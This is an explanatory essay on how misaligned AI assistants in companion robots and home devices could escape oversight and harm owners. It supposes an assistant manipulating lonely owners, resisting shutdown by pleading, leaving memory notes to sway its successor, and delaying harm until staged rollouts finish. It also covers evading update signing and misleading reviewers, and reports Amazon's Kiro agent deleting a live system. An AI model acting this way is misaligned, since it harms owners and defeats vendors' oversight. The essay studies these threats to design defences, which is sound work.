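A companion robot is a robot that people buy mainly for company, and its most important actuator is its voice. The Eiliko, made by Energize Lab, clips onto a bag or sits on a desk and reacts to touch, voice and mood, according to Notebookcheck's *Eiliko*. It can't unlock a door or pick up a knife, so a misaligned assistant running on it would cause harm by changing what its owner believes and therefore does.

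Makers want owners to grow attached to these machines. In Energize Lab's *Our Story*, the creator of the Eiliko's predecessor recalls dreaming of a robot friend since childhood. In May 2026, Colin Angle, who used to run the company that makes the Roomba, unveiled a furry prototype called the Familiar. Banino (2026) explains in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that its personality develops as its relationship with its owner deepens. Banino also points out that people already name their robot vacuums and sometimes mourn them when they break, so a robot doesn't need much charm to win affection.

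Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested three AI toys for children and found design features meant to create emotional attachment. The toys also collected extensive data in private spaces. Collins (2026) reports in *This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go* that an MIT professor wants such toys to stop saying "I love you".

Unlike smart speakers, which people mostly use for timers and music, companion robots are made for personal conversation. Owners tell them about their day, their family and their worries, and the robots store what they say.

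### The Eiliko exposure

In October 2026 The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer who had found the flaw in DJI's robot vacuums, could read 13 million conversations between Eiliko robots and their owners. The conversations came from about 68,000 robots, apparently the whole active fleet, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). That is about 190 conversations per robot.

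To test the claim, a reporter at The Verge bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. He asked whether it ever told anyone else what he said, a question that also opens LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών* (2026). The robot replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

Energize Lab's service had also turned the conversations into profiles, with names, birthdays, jobs, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 of the profiles were of children. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker as a kind, hardworking woman who had difficulty trusting her family and felt isolated. Azdoufal could search the whole database by keyword. When he entered "suicide", he found passages in which owners asked about death.

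He also changed what the reporter's Eiliko said by altering its memory and the way its language model responded. The robot then called him Martha, told him his parents had died in a crash, and claimed that the Earth is flat. When he said a teacher had taught him otherwise, it answered that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself. Some safeguards held, since it still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

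Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to every Eiliko at once, but the published demonstration involved only one robot. TechSpot says Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

Other makers have leaked children's conversations. Bondu left more than 50,000 chat logs open to anyone with a Gmail account before it fixed the flaw, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Senator Blackburn's office wrote to Miko, another robot maker, that congressional staff had found what appeared to be all of its toy's spoken replies since December 2025 on a public server.

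A person chose the goal in the Eiliko case, but the case is still informative about misalignment because Azdoufal changed the robot's character through the vendor's service, without installing new software on the robot. When a robot acts mainly through its voice, access to the vendor's service may therefore give much of the control that would require the ability to update the software on other devices. A misaligned assistant might not need even that access, because it already chooses what the robot says in its own household.

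If an assistant can store notes about its owner in memory, and the vendor later replaces the model, the new model will probably read those notes. A misaligned assistant could try to influence its successor this way, which would be far more direct than relying on the vendor to train a new model on its transcripts. The vendor could erase the memory, but it is a large part of what owners value. No companion robot is known to have tried to influence its successor through stored notes.

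### How persuasive AI can be

The best evidence on persuasion comes from studies of text chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

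The AI models' toughest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Then 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

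The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people were very poor at noticing which conversation partners had made false claims.

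The same team also tested whether AI could get people to give money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new choice about four and a half months later.

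A robot that talks aloud would probably be less persuasive per conversation than the AI in the study, which wrote about 1,900 words in a typical exchange. At 150 words a minute, a robot would need nearly 13 minutes to say that much. That would leave the owner about one minute of a 14-minute conversation, which few people would tolerate. But the people in the study were talking to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A companion robot has such a relationship with its owner, or at least the owner feels that it does.

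### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Participants in those experiments were paid to discuss a policy. To stay unnoticed, a misaligned assistant would have to slip its arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Researchers built their own chatbot and had people use it for four weeks so that it became familiar. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, a chatbot openly argued against the views of users in one of those other groups, in a single conversation with each user.

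The table gives the main results. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so the first row shows how large each shift was compared with ordinary differences of opinion.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
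| Range of uncertainty for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words | 212 words |

Many people in the group never saw the hidden argument. After five weeks, only a third had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but by the end 40% of the group had still not seen the chatbot mention it. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

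The rarity of the hidden argument doesn't fully explain its small effect. Among people who received it, the estimated effect was still 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

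A smaller test in the same project suggests that a slanted chatbot works better when the conversation is already about the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to favour social media or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

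### Hidden influence across a fleet

If a misaligned assistant talked to ten million owners, a shift of one percentage point would change 100,000 people's answers, which could matter in a close election. But the range in the table runs from 160,000 people moving the wrong way to 370,000 moving the intended way, so the assistant could not count on any effect. One open conversation with each owner might change 2.1 million answers, but ten million owners would have heard their robot campaign, and many would surely complain.

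Even with the restrained version, people in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues expect this to deter companies. The deterrent looks fairly weak, since the group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, but a vendor could look for these differences in its customer surveys.

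These results are reassuring about covert political campaigns but less so about companion robots, because the chatbot had to wait for basic income to come up. An owner may talk to a companion every evening about loneliness, a quarrel with a sister or how much they like the robot. An assistant trying to make people depend on it would have a chance to do so in most of those conversations, and a remark such as "your sister never listens to you" would not sound like campaigning. Neither experiment measured this kind of influence.

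The assistant could also target only some owners, which would make it harder to catch. The profiles at Energize Lab identified people who felt isolated or distrusted their families, and an assistant with service-level access to such records could target only such people. Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders audit chatbots by sending them the same prompts over time and checking whether the answers change. This method works for a bias that affects every user, but it would work less well on a robot that behaves differently after six months with a lonely owner, because an auditor's test account has no such history. Auditors could invent long histories for their test accounts, though the assistant might recognise them as fake.

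An assistant might try hardest to persuade the people who oversee it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on their auditors. In a home, the owner has the most immediate control over a robot.

### Switching off a robot that objects

Owners can usually stop a companion robot by switching it off, but some may not want to. The best-known experiment on this is Aike Horstmann and colleagues' *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). Participants spent a short time with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and the experimenter then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was afraid.

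Of the 43 people who heard a robot plead not to be switched off, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot made no plea. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for the robot, and some felt they should respect its wishes.

This is good evidence that a plea works, but weaker evidence about attachment. The robot had been chatty and personal with some participants and businesslike with others, and people hesitated longest when a businesslike robot objected. The researchers thought the sudden emotion might have surprised these participants. No participant had owned the robot for months or had a safety reason to switch it off.

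In an earlier experiment, described in *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, Bartneck and colleagues (2007) had people play a game with a cat-faced robot and then switch it off while it pleaded with them. People hesitated almost three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable as when it had been neither.

Software companions already discourage people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 goodbyes from six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies pressured the user, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments, the most effective replies increased users' activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. The letter from Senator Blackburn's office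 raises a similar concern about toys that make it hard for children to disengage.

These apps probably behave this way because longer conversations are good for business. But a vendor that rewards a model for long conversations may be training it, intentionally or not, to resist being switched off. This resistance would also look normal, because people who often hear a companion say "please don't go" would be unlikely to treat the same words as a warning sign during an emergency.

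If a vendor discovered a dangerous fault and asked the owners of 68,000 robots to switch them off, and the owners refused at the rate in Horstmann's experiment, about 20,000 robots would stay on. The real number could be much lower, because a safety warning is a strong reason to act, or higher, because the owners would have had months to become attached. If the robot was a child's toy, a parent would usually decide, and the child might be upset.

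The robot could also argue against the warning. One Eiliko told a reporter that his teacher was wrong, and a robot like it could tell an owner that the recall notice was a scam. The vendor should therefore contact owners by a route the assistant doesn't control, such as a letter, rather than rely on the robot to deliver the message or report the owner's reply. A physical off switch would also help, but only if somebody was willing to press it.

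If a robot depends on the cloud, the vendor can stop the model on its own servers without asking owners, but their attachment can still influence the vendor's decision. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Nobody had found that GPT-4o was dangerous, and a vendor with clear evidence of danger would have a much stronger reason to resist such protests. But evidence is more likely to be ambiguous in the early stages of a problem, and complaints from grieving customers could then delay or reverse the decision to stop the model.

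A vendor could make it easier for owners to accept a robot being switched off by promising to keep its memories and restore them later. But the vendor would need to inspect those memories first, because a misaligned assistant might have left notes in them for the model that replaced it.

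## Who can change the software on a device

Vendors send new software to phones, speakers and robots many times during a product's life, usually without asking the owner about each change. Whoever controls these updates has update-level access, which a misaligned assistant could use to make devices ignore a command meant to stop it. This access is harder to get when more separate people and machines have to cooperate before a device accepts new software.

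### From source code to a restarted phone

Android is a useful example because Google publishes its update process for phone makers to adapt. An update starts as source code, and anyone with permission to change that code can alter the update. This increasingly includes AI. According to The Stack, Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that AI agents wrote about half of the company's code. Reviewers can reject a harmful change, but if they miss it, it will go through every later step as the vendor's own work.

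A build server turns the source code into the program that the phone runs. Someone who controls this server can add things that aren't in the source code, so even a reviewer who read every line of it would not find them.

The vendor then signs the finished package with a private key, which is a secret number. The phone holds a matching public key that can check a signature but can't create one. Any change to the package after signing makes the signature invalid. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Sign builds for release*, some vendors keep their private keys, encrypted, in the same system as their source code, while others keep them on a computer with no network connection. CalyxOS, an Android-based phone system, signs its updates offline in a special hardware module. An AI agent that works on the source code might find an encrypted key stored beside it, but it would need a person's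 help to use a key on a disconnected computer.

A signature shows only that someone used the key, not that anyone examined the software. If the vendor has automated the signing, its system may sign whatever the build server produces.

Release servers offer the signed package to a small share of phones first, then to the rest in stages. Whoever runs these servers can't alter the package, but can decide who receives it and when. They could send a version to only one household, or withhold a fix from everyone.

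The phone rejects an update package unless it is signed with an expected key. If the signature is valid, installation can begin while the owner is using the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes phones with room for two copies of the operating system. The phone writes the update over the unused copy, then reads it back and checks that its hash, a short fingerprint of the data, matches the expected one. It switches to the new copy at the next restart. Google's own update program typically doesn't tell the owner that this has happened.

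If the new copy fails to start after several attempts, the phone returns to the old one. This protects owners from broken updates, but not from harmful ones that start normally.

Phones also block old versions of their software, because an attacker might otherwise reinstall an earlier version of Android with a known flaw and use the flaw to take permanent control. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains that a phone typically records its most recent version in storage that reveals tampering, and won't start anything older. If a misaligned assistant got an altered version released, this protection might make phones reject the earlier, clean one. The vendor would have to sign the clean software again under a higher version number, though the altered version might have stopped phones from accepting any updates.

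### Changes that need no update

An assistant can change much faster than the device it runs through, because the vendor's servers hold the model, the standing instructions loaded before each conversation, and the settings that determine which tools it can use. A vendor could rewrite the instructions and, within hours, change how every speaker in the fleet answers without updating the software on the speakers.

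None of the phone's protections apply to such a change, because the speaker has no new package to check, no older copy to return to and no version number by which the owner could notice it. Azdoufal changed an Eiliko's character this way, through the vendor's service. But when a model runs on the device itself, its weights have to arrive as a download that the device can check.

Vendors want this speed because it lets them correct a dangerous answer within minutes, while an update may take weeks to reach every device. But the people and programs that can edit the instructions have a great deal of power over the fleet. If a misaligned assistant could edit its own instructions, it might delete the one sentence, in what may be thousands of words, that tells it to ask before unlocking a door. It still couldn't give itself a command that the lock's maker had never listed.

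The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows what can go wrong when a vendor treats its fast update channel as less risky than its slow one. CrowdStrike is a security company whose monitoring program, the sensor, runs on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, the files that define which suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for, skipped these stages. Once an automatic validator had checked a file, CrowdStrike sent it straight to customers, including those who had chosen an older sensor.

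At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a faulty file that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by 29 July.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the files, which could refer to 21 values, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. In the tests and in the earlier files, the 21st entry was a wildcard that matched anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the new entries on 19 July required a specific match, so the sensor tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed. The file had passed validation because the validator was also written for 21 values.

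CrowdStrike correctly stressed that the file was configuration data and "not code", but the file still crashed the computers. An assistant's instructions aren't code either, yet they influence what it does with a lock. They are easier to correct than CrowdStrike's file because they stay on the vendor's servers, so nothing on the device needs repair. Anything the assistant did before the correction may be harder to put right.

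### Dividing the power to sign

If one key can approve an update, one theft, one dishonest employee or one badly supervised AI agent may be enough to change the software on every device. The Update Framework is a published design meant to avoid this by dividing the authority to sign among four roles, each with its own keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux.

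| Role | What its signature confirms | Where the keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys the other roles may use | Offline |
| Targets | The size and hash of each genuine update file | Offline |
| Snapshot | Which lists of files belong together | Preferably offline |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | Online, in an automated system |

The timestamp role needs an online key because it signs so often. A thief who stole only that key could interfere with the delivery of updates but couldn't make a device install the thief's own software. The design forbids automated online keys in any role that devices ultimately trust to approve files, so an AI agent running the release servers could announce updates but not approve them.

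The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that every signed list also has an expiry date. Without one, somebody could hide a new update indefinitely by repeatedly sending the device an old list with a genuine signature. A misaligned assistant might do this to avoid being replaced. With an expiry date, the device eventually detects that the list is out of date and reports a possible attack, although it still doesn't have the update.

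A role can require signatures from several keys, and the number required is called the threshold. To replace the root keys, a vendor needs signatures from a threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new ones. If attackers obtain a threshold of root keys, the designers consider safe recovery "nearly impossible". A vendor can also use a single key for everything, which the designers call insecure, so adopting the framework does not guarantee much of its protection. Google's Fuchsia, an operating system the company has used on its Nest Hub displays, follows the framework with some differences, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

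Uptane adapts these ideas to cars and trucks, and its designers say it could also suit other connected devices. It keeps signed information in two separate repositories. People mainly control the Image repository, which holds the approved software and changes rarely. An automated system mainly controls the Director repository, which specifies the software each vehicle should install. A vehicle's main computer accepts an update only if the information in both repositories matches.

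This would suit a group of home devices with an AI agent managing their updates. The agent could run the Director and decide which thermostats needed a fix, but it could choose only from software that people had approved. The approved list can include a release counter and the compatible hardware, which would stop the agent from sending an old version or one meant for a different device.

The protection depends on keeping the two repositories separate. Uptane assumes that an attacker may control one but not both, and an agent with administrator access to both would break that assumption. The standard also defines a role as a party that may be "human or machine", so a vendor could follow it without any person approving the software. It explicitly excludes from its scope malicious code inside a trusted package and attacks on the build system. If an AI agent added harmful code to the source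 and the signers approved it, Uptane would deliver it to every device.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five employees each hold a signing key, and a device accepts an update only if at least three of them have signed it. A thief with two keys can't release an update, and the vendor can still send out a fix after losing two keys.

The arrangement also protects against careless reviewers, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. Let *q* be the chance that one signer approves a harmful update. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is

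*P* = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

If each signer misses the problem 10% of the time, *P* is about 0.86%. Requiring three signatures makes the mistake about twelve times less likely than relying on one signer.

But a large update may alter thousands of files, and no signer will read them all. The vendor might reasonably ask an AI model to explain what has changed and flag anything suspicious. If all five signers rely on the same explanation, their decisions are no longer independent. Let *c* be the chance that the explanation hides the problem so well that everyone who relies on it approves. The chance of releasing the harmful update becomes

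*c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*.

The table uses a *c* of 20% and again assumes that signers who aren't misled miss the problem 10% of the time. It also shows the effect of raising the threshold to four.

| How the signers review the update | Three of five must sign | Four of five must sign |
|---|---|---|
| All five investigate independently | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| All five rely on the same AI | 20.7% | 20.0% |
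| Two rely on the AI and three investigate independently | 6.1% | 0.6% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When all the signers rely on one AI, the risk stays at or above *c* however many signatures the vendor requires. A higher threshold helps again once some signers have their own source of information. They could use a model from a different developer, or each could read a different part of the code in full. The drawback of a higher threshold is that the vendor can lose fewer keys before it is unable to sign software.

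In this example, a misaligned model could get the five genuine signatures on the update just by writing a misleading explanation, without stealing a key.

### Faults that wait

A staged release is meant to catch problems that the signers miss. After the July failure, CrowdStrike began sending its Rapid Response Content to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups of computers. After each stage, it waits and checks the telemetry for crashes, spikes in false alarms and loss of performance.

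Releasing an update to a small share of devices first works well for catching faults that appear quickly. If a vendor with ten million speakers sends an update to 1% of them, and the update crashes one speaker in every thousand during the first week, the vendor should see about 100 crashes and can stop the release. But if the update contains code that does nothing for 60 days, the first 100,000 speakers will seem to work normally until then. Starting with a larger group wouldn't help, because the code would be inactive on those speakers too.

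CrowdStrike's failure illustrates both situations. The file released on 19 July made computers crash almost immediately, so trying it on a small group first would very probably have exposed the fault. The miscount in the sensor's code had gone through all the normal stages and had been on customers' computers since 28 February. It stayed harmless for 142 days because nothing triggered it. Nobody had planned that delay, but it was enough for the tests to miss the error.

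A misaligned assistant could deliberately delay acting until a certain date, until the release had reached most of the fleet, or until someone used a rare phrase, like the meaningless word that set off the kitchen robot in the Binghamton experiment. It might also recognise the vendor's test devices, perhaps because nobody used them for everyday conversation.

Vendors can make it less effective to delay harmful behaviour until after an update is released. They can set the clocks on some test devices months ahead, which would expose behaviour tied to a date. They can also keep a random sample of customers on the previous version for a few months and compare their devices with the updated ones. If the updated speakers began to unlock doors more often in March, the comparison would reveal it, but most customers would already have the update. The customers in the sample would also have to wait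 for security fixes, so this method works better for new features.

The same methods work for changes on the servers. A vendor can try new instructions on 1% of conversations before using them everywhere, and can switch back to the old ones almost immediately.

### What one update did to the Pixel 4a

A vendor can keep control over a device's software after selling it, as Google did with the Pixel 4a phone. According to Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program*, every Pixel 4a was to receive an automatic update from 8 January 2025 and restart by itself to apply it. The update reduced the battery's capacity on some of the phones, which Google called "Impacted Devices".

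Google said the Pixel 4a update was meant to improve the battery's "stability" and gave few details. Android Authority's *Pixel 4a is being recalled* (2025) reports that the update lowered the maximum voltage of batteries from one supplier, Lishen, from 4.45 V to 3.95 V. This 11% reduction cut the batteries' capacity by 56%, because a lithium battery stores most of its charge within a narrow range of voltages. After the update, some owners' phones lasted only minutes on a charge.

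The update was the remedy in a safety recall, so owners didn't have to return their phones. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC (2025), warned in its recall notice that the battery could overheat, with a risk of fire and burns. Google offered affected owners a choice of compensation, including a free replacement battery in some countries, until 8 January 2026.

Some owners preferred the risk and tried to avoid the update. Google had removed the older software from its website, which made it harder for those who had updated to go back. Some owners had used a hidden developer menu to turn off the setting that installs downloaded updates at the next restart. This worked for about six months, but in July 2025 several of them wrote on Reddit that their phones had updated anyway. Android Authority's *Google just forced some Pixel 4a holdouts to finally install their battery-nerfing* (2025)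 could not establish how Google had done it. The evidence is a few owners' posts, but their accounts agree.

Google had a strong case for acting, since a burning phone endangers everyone in the building. Samsung had gone further in 2016, when it used an update to stop Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging. But this kind of access works whatever the reason for using it, so a misaligned assistant that had it could also change a product's physical behaviour in a way the owner had tried to refuse. It might not be able to make a battery dangerous, because batteries usually contain their own protective circuits, but it could certainly make a phone much less useful.

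The update also behaved differently on phones of the same model, depending on their battery. Someone who tested a Pixel 4a with an unaffected battery would have found nothing wrong. An altered update could similarly target only certain homes, so a researcher who bought one device from a shop might never see the harmful behaviour.

### AI agents with an engineer's permissions

Nobody is known to have given a home assistant control over its vendor's updates. But companies have given AI agents access to the systems behind their products, and an AWS outage in December 2025 shows how such access can go wrong.

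The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost the use of the system for 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Amazon would normally have required a second person to approve such a change, but this engineer didn't need approval.

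Amazon disputes this interpretation. It blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the interruption and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

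The two accounts are more alike than they seem, since both describe an agent that made a destructive change because somebody had given it too much access through an engineer's role. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the system, but that person would have had to think of deleting a live system and then go through with it. Here, according to one senior AWS employee, the engineers let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention". Nothing in either account suggests that Kiro had an aim of its own. Deleting and rebuilding is an ordinary way to repair a computer system, and Kiro seems to have chosen it at a bad time.

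Cost Explorer is also very different from a fleet of speakers, but the case matters for devices because the agent got its access without breaking into anything or stealing keys. If an engineer's role allowed changes to source code or release servers, an agent using that role could make them too, and an automated signing system would probably treat the agent's changes the same as the engineer's.

Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems but, as The Stack points out, didn't specify who counts as a "peer". A human colleague who investigates the change would be a real obstacle. Another copy of the same agent would be a much weaker one, for the same reason that five signers are little better than one if they all read the same explanation.

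People can also make faulty changes by following an AI agent's wrong advice. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, and in the longest, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". An internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. A senior vice president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, though Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

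In that incident, the agent may not have had permission to change anything, but the engineer did and trusted its advice. Removing an agent's access is therefore only a partial safeguard if people who still have access do what the agent recommends.

### Checking the software from outside

Outsiders can sometimes use reproducible builds to check that a vendor's software matches its source code. Two computers that build the same source code usually produce slightly different files, for example because each records the time. If programmers remove these differences, anyone with the source code can rebuild the software and compare the result with the official version, bit for bit. If the vendor's build server had added something that wasn't in the source code, the two files would differ.

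Since May 2026, Debian, a free operating system, has blocked new packages that others can't reproduce and updates that make an existing package impossible to reproduce, though it allows exceptions (Gevers, 2026). More than 98% of the packages in its test version already met the standard, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, so the requirement is practical even for a very large collection of software.

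It is hard for outsiders to check a robot vacuum's software by rebuilding it, because they need the source code, which makers of home devices often keep secret. A maker could instead give the code to an independent auditor to rebuild, or build every update on two systems with separate staff and compare the results. Neither method would find harmful code already in the source, because every rebuild would include it.

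A vendor's genuine key may also sign software the vendor never meant to release, and a public log of released software addresses this problem. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and an entry in the log a "certificate of intent". Google's log covers its official Android apps released after 1 May 2026, and the parts of the operating system that it updates separately. If a phone contains a Google app from after that date that isn't in the log, Google didn't intend to release it.

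Google's log uses hashes to expose any change to an old entry. Google once added a test entry by mistake and can't remove it, and now cites that entry as evidence that the design works.

The log's main purpose is to expose secret updates aimed at particular people. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post on the reasons for the log, davek is concerned about dishonest employees, attacks on suppliers and secret court orders. An AI agent that had gained use of a signing key would pose a similar threat. It could still sign an altered app for one government official's phone, but the app would either be missing from the log or appear in it, where researchers could find it.

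Somebody has to compare the phone with the log to detect such an app, and the log doesn't show whether an official release is safe. If an agent got harmful code through the normal review, Google would record the result like any other version. Investigators could still use the log to establish exactly when the altered version first appeared.

A larger gap is that Google's log covers software on the phone, while the most important changes to an assistant may happen on servers. In davek's view, checking cloud services without checking the device is "security theater", because altered software on a phone could replace the cloud service the owner thinks they are using. Checking only the device is also inadequate, because an owner could confirm that every app on a phone was genuine and still not know that the assistant had received new instructions an hour earlier.

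Vendors could keep the same kind of log for their servers, recording a hash of each model, set of standing instructions and list of permitted tools, along with the time each came into use. The hashes wouldn't reveal the instructions, so a vendor could keep the instructions confidential and show them to an investigator later. The log couldn't easily include an assistant's memory of each household, because that memory differs from home to home and changes after almost every conversation.

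## Permissions for assistants on phones and in homes

An assistant with user-level access can do only what its permissions allow, though a software update can change what they allow. Phone makers designed permissions for apps that each do one job, such as taking photos or showing a bank balance, so they work poorly for an assistant that operates all the other apps.

### How Android grants permissions

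Android runs each app in a sandbox, where it can use its own files but can't read another app's data or press its buttons. An app needs a permission to reach most of the sensitive data and features outside its sandbox. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* divides these into install-time, runtime and special permissions. Install-time permissions include normal and signature permissions, which differ greatly in how much power they give.

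| Class | How an app gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Automatically, when the owner installs the app | Using the internet |
| Signature | Automatically, but only if the app has the same digital signature as the software that defined the permission | Simulating touches on the screen |
| Runtime | The owner taps "Allow" while using the app | Using the camera, location or contacts |
| Special | The owner switches it on in the phone's settings | Drawing over other apps |

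Before Android 6.0, owners accepted an app's sensitive permissions all at once when they installed it. Newer versions show these requests while the app is running, according to the Android Open Source Project. This lets an owner connect a request for the camera with the photo they are about to take.

INJECT_EVENTS is the signature permission that lets a program create taps, swipes and key presses, which other apps receive as if the user had made them. Android gives it to the system and to the shell, a command-line tool for developers, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*. An app from a store can't normally get it, because the phone's maker has to sign the app as part of the system and the owner has no setting for granting it.

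Each runtime permission covers one kind of data or hardware, so an owner can let an app see their contacts but not their location. An assistant that can read the screen and tap doesn't need these permissions separately. It can open the map to see where the owner is, or open a messaging app and write as the owner. Unless the maker prevents it, the assistant might also tap "Allow" when Android asks the owner for a permission. INJECT_EVENTS combined with screen reading therefore gives an assistant nearly the same access as having every permission the owner has given to any app.

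Other companies' apps also lose a protection, because a tap no longer has to come from a person. Sacks (2026) reports in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not tell an AI agent's actions from the customer's.

Assistants can get similar powers through Android's accessibility services, which help people with disabilities use their phones. Sacks describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute of six Chinese phones with AI agents. The agents used accessibility permissions to read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chats, and to tap and swipe without notifying the user. Some phones switched the permission off after a task, but others left it on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

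### The Doubao phone

ByteDance's assistant Doubao had the stronger permission. On 1 December 2025, ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone for developers and industry professionals with Doubao built in. The first batch was about 30,000 phones, according to Counterpoint Research's *Doubao AI Smartphone's Rise Challenges Existing App Ecosystems*. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) cites technical experts who said ZTE had given the assistant the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which made it effectively part of the operating system.

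An official video showed Doubao comparing prices in rival shopping apps and booking restaurants, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Doubao could also order takeaways and reply to messages in WeChat, which most people in China use for chatting and paying.

Other companies reacted within days. WeChat logged Doubao users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to turn the assistant off before continuing. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reports that the shopping app Taobao and three other Alibaba apps blocked logins, and Sacks says Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, did too. WeChat denied deliberately acting against Doubao and suggested that the assistant had triggered existing security controls.

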